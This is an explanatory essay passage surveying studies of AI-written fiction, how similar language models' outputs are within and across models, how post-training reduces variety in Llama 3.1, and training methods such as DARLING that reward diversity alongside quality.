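Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Sydney Sears of Villanova University tested complete short stories, three by a human and three by ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that each participant rated one story and was told, sometimes falsely, who had written it. The 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories labelled as human-written higher, regardless of who wrote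 them. In a follow-up test, people shown one story of each kind did no better than chance at telling them apart, though those more familiar with AI did better.

This study is decent evidence that ordinary readers don't find ChatGPT's stories worse than human ones. But the result depends heavily on which three human stories the researchers chose, and the study appeared in August 2026, so its AI stories may come from a considerably older model. A reader who sees only one ChatGPT story also can't notice that others would be much like it.

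*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a different result for longer, translated texts. Keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. When they read closely, passage by passage, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgements. Among those who read for immersion, 19 of 30 preferred it, which could have been chance. The AI translation scored higher on every automatic measure, including language-model judges.

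### Similarity within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured sameness directly by having each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The requests came from chatbot users, who had asked for things like a motto or a product description. The paper concentrates on 25 models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

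The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity score of 1 means two answers have the same position, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and filtered out the least likely tokens, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

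Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text from one another's models, but they couldn't check this.

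Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two product descriptions will share vocabulary and format even if they have nothing else in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, but much less than the original figures suggest.

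Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and described two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label the comparison in each of the 750 answers.

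| Comparison | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In data from the original study, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives, rather than two groups.

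The researchers summarise this with a measure similar to perplexity. It was 1.86 for the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, so the models varied less than if they had chosen evenly between two ideas. But time was an unusually bad case, and most of the 11 other topics produced more variety. Changing the prompt also increased variety, as it did with verbalized sampling.

The experiments show that models repeat themselves, but neither team collected answers from people, so the results don't show whether prediction or later training is responsible. A model that compares time to a river is matching its data if 80% of people would do the same, but something has narrowed its output if only 20% would.

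Each company's models seem to have a distinct house style, even where models from different companies choose the same metaphor. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies, and found that recent models could name the company behind a text. Their explanations associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations.

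### Base models and their post-trained versions

A better way to find the cause is to compare a base model with versions of itself after further training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) did this with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. They tested Meta's chat version and three stages of another post-training recipe, Tulu 3: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

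In the first test, each model had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models chose fairly evenly, while the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. People also favour 7, and it was the base models' most common answer too, but by a much smaller margin. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a preference already in the data.

Predictability made the models do worse at rock paper scissors and at a version of hide and seek in which they chose one of seven hiding places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger models.

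| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both made the model more predictable, and both had reduced the variety of Tulu's poems, so the choice of loss can't fully explain these effects.

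The last test used four-line poems on everyday subjects. Crowdworkers compared poems from the base model, Meta's version and the full Tulu model, and West and Potts ranked 15 poems on each of four subjects. The base model wrote the most original poem on every subject but never the most pleasant one. One of its coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while Tulu's has "Rich aroma fills the air". The base model also wrote the preferred poem overall on one of the four subjects, but its poems had the worst median rank for overall preference, 10.5 out of 15.

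These results are good evidence that post-training causes much of the sameness, at least in Llama 3.1, but they don't show that base models write better. This small group of crowdworkers slightly preferred less original poems, which fits other researchers' findings that raters favor the familiar. Experts might have ranked the poems differently, since trained writers and general readers disagreed sharply about prompted prose.

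### Explanations from people who build and use the models

In his Interconnects essay, written with models such as GPT-5 Pro in mind, the language model trainer Nathan Lambert blames weaknesses in their writing on how developers collect ratings, as well as on the pooling of tastes and the competition between goals. Good writing often takes longer to read, so raters paid per item have a reason to prefer answers they can finish quickly. Developers also train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, but he thinks the best writing openly takes a view.

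His other explanation is that little of the money in AI comes from writing, so no company will give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. He cites GPT-4.5, which by most accounts wrote a little better than its rivals but was soon withdrawn because it was too slow and expensive.

Lambert thinks base models show that great writing is possible but can't produce it reliably. He wants developers to build a model with a strong personality and opinions, which he says would require an entirely new post-training process. The experiment with GPT-4o suggests that a small change can sometimes have a large effect, since the median cost of fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words was $81. But that model imitated an existing voice a page at a time, while Lambert wants a model with its own voice.

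Gwern Branwen puts more weight on how people use a model. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), he describes prompts that have a model produce many ideas, rank them and develop the best. He thought models had become good enough by the first half of 2025 for a person to select worthwhile writing from their output. He warns against small models whose output has lost its variety, because searching through near-identical drafts is useless.

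A writer choosing among drafts is doing Best-of-N with their own taste as the score, so the result depends on coverage in the same way. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely drafts adds 10 bits of information about what the writer wants that the prompt didn't contain.

Branwen also supplies such information in advance. He has had a model write a style manual from his essays, and has proposed that models interview users about their tastes. Another of his methods is to ask a chatbot to edit a good passage, which usually makes it blander, and then to show the model those edits as examples of what not to do. He offers these methods from experience, without controlled tests.

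### Rewarding variety and quality together

Developers can also change the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier identifies which of them mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. DARLING multiplies this share by a reward model's quality score.

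Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, and each of the other two has a diversity of 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, so a "bug" joke with a quality score of 0.9 gets 0.6, and one of the others with a score of 0.7 gets 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have favoured the "bug" joke.

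The researchers applied the method to two Llama chat models from 2024 and compared it with training on quality alone.

| Model | Training | Wins on general requests | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None added | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | None added | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
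| | Quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Before this training, the larger model suggested Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

The gain in variety is convincing, but it is less certain that the writing improved, because no human readers judged it. GPT-4o judged the responses to general requests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing. Automatic judges had favoured translations that readers considered worse, and Lambert says that models with lower scores on AlpacaEval, the source of the win rates here, often suit his team better. The evidence from mathematics is firmer. On competition problems, DARLING beat training on correctness alone both at pass@1 and when the models had many attempts, so rewarding variety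 during training doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a post-trained model to insert a marker into its own text, after which it writes more freely, as a base model would. Human annotators rated the resulting stories more creative than the original model's in 70.3% of cases, and the paper reports no loss of quality. The new model also gained about five points more on a standard mathematics test than the original did from the same reinforcement learning.
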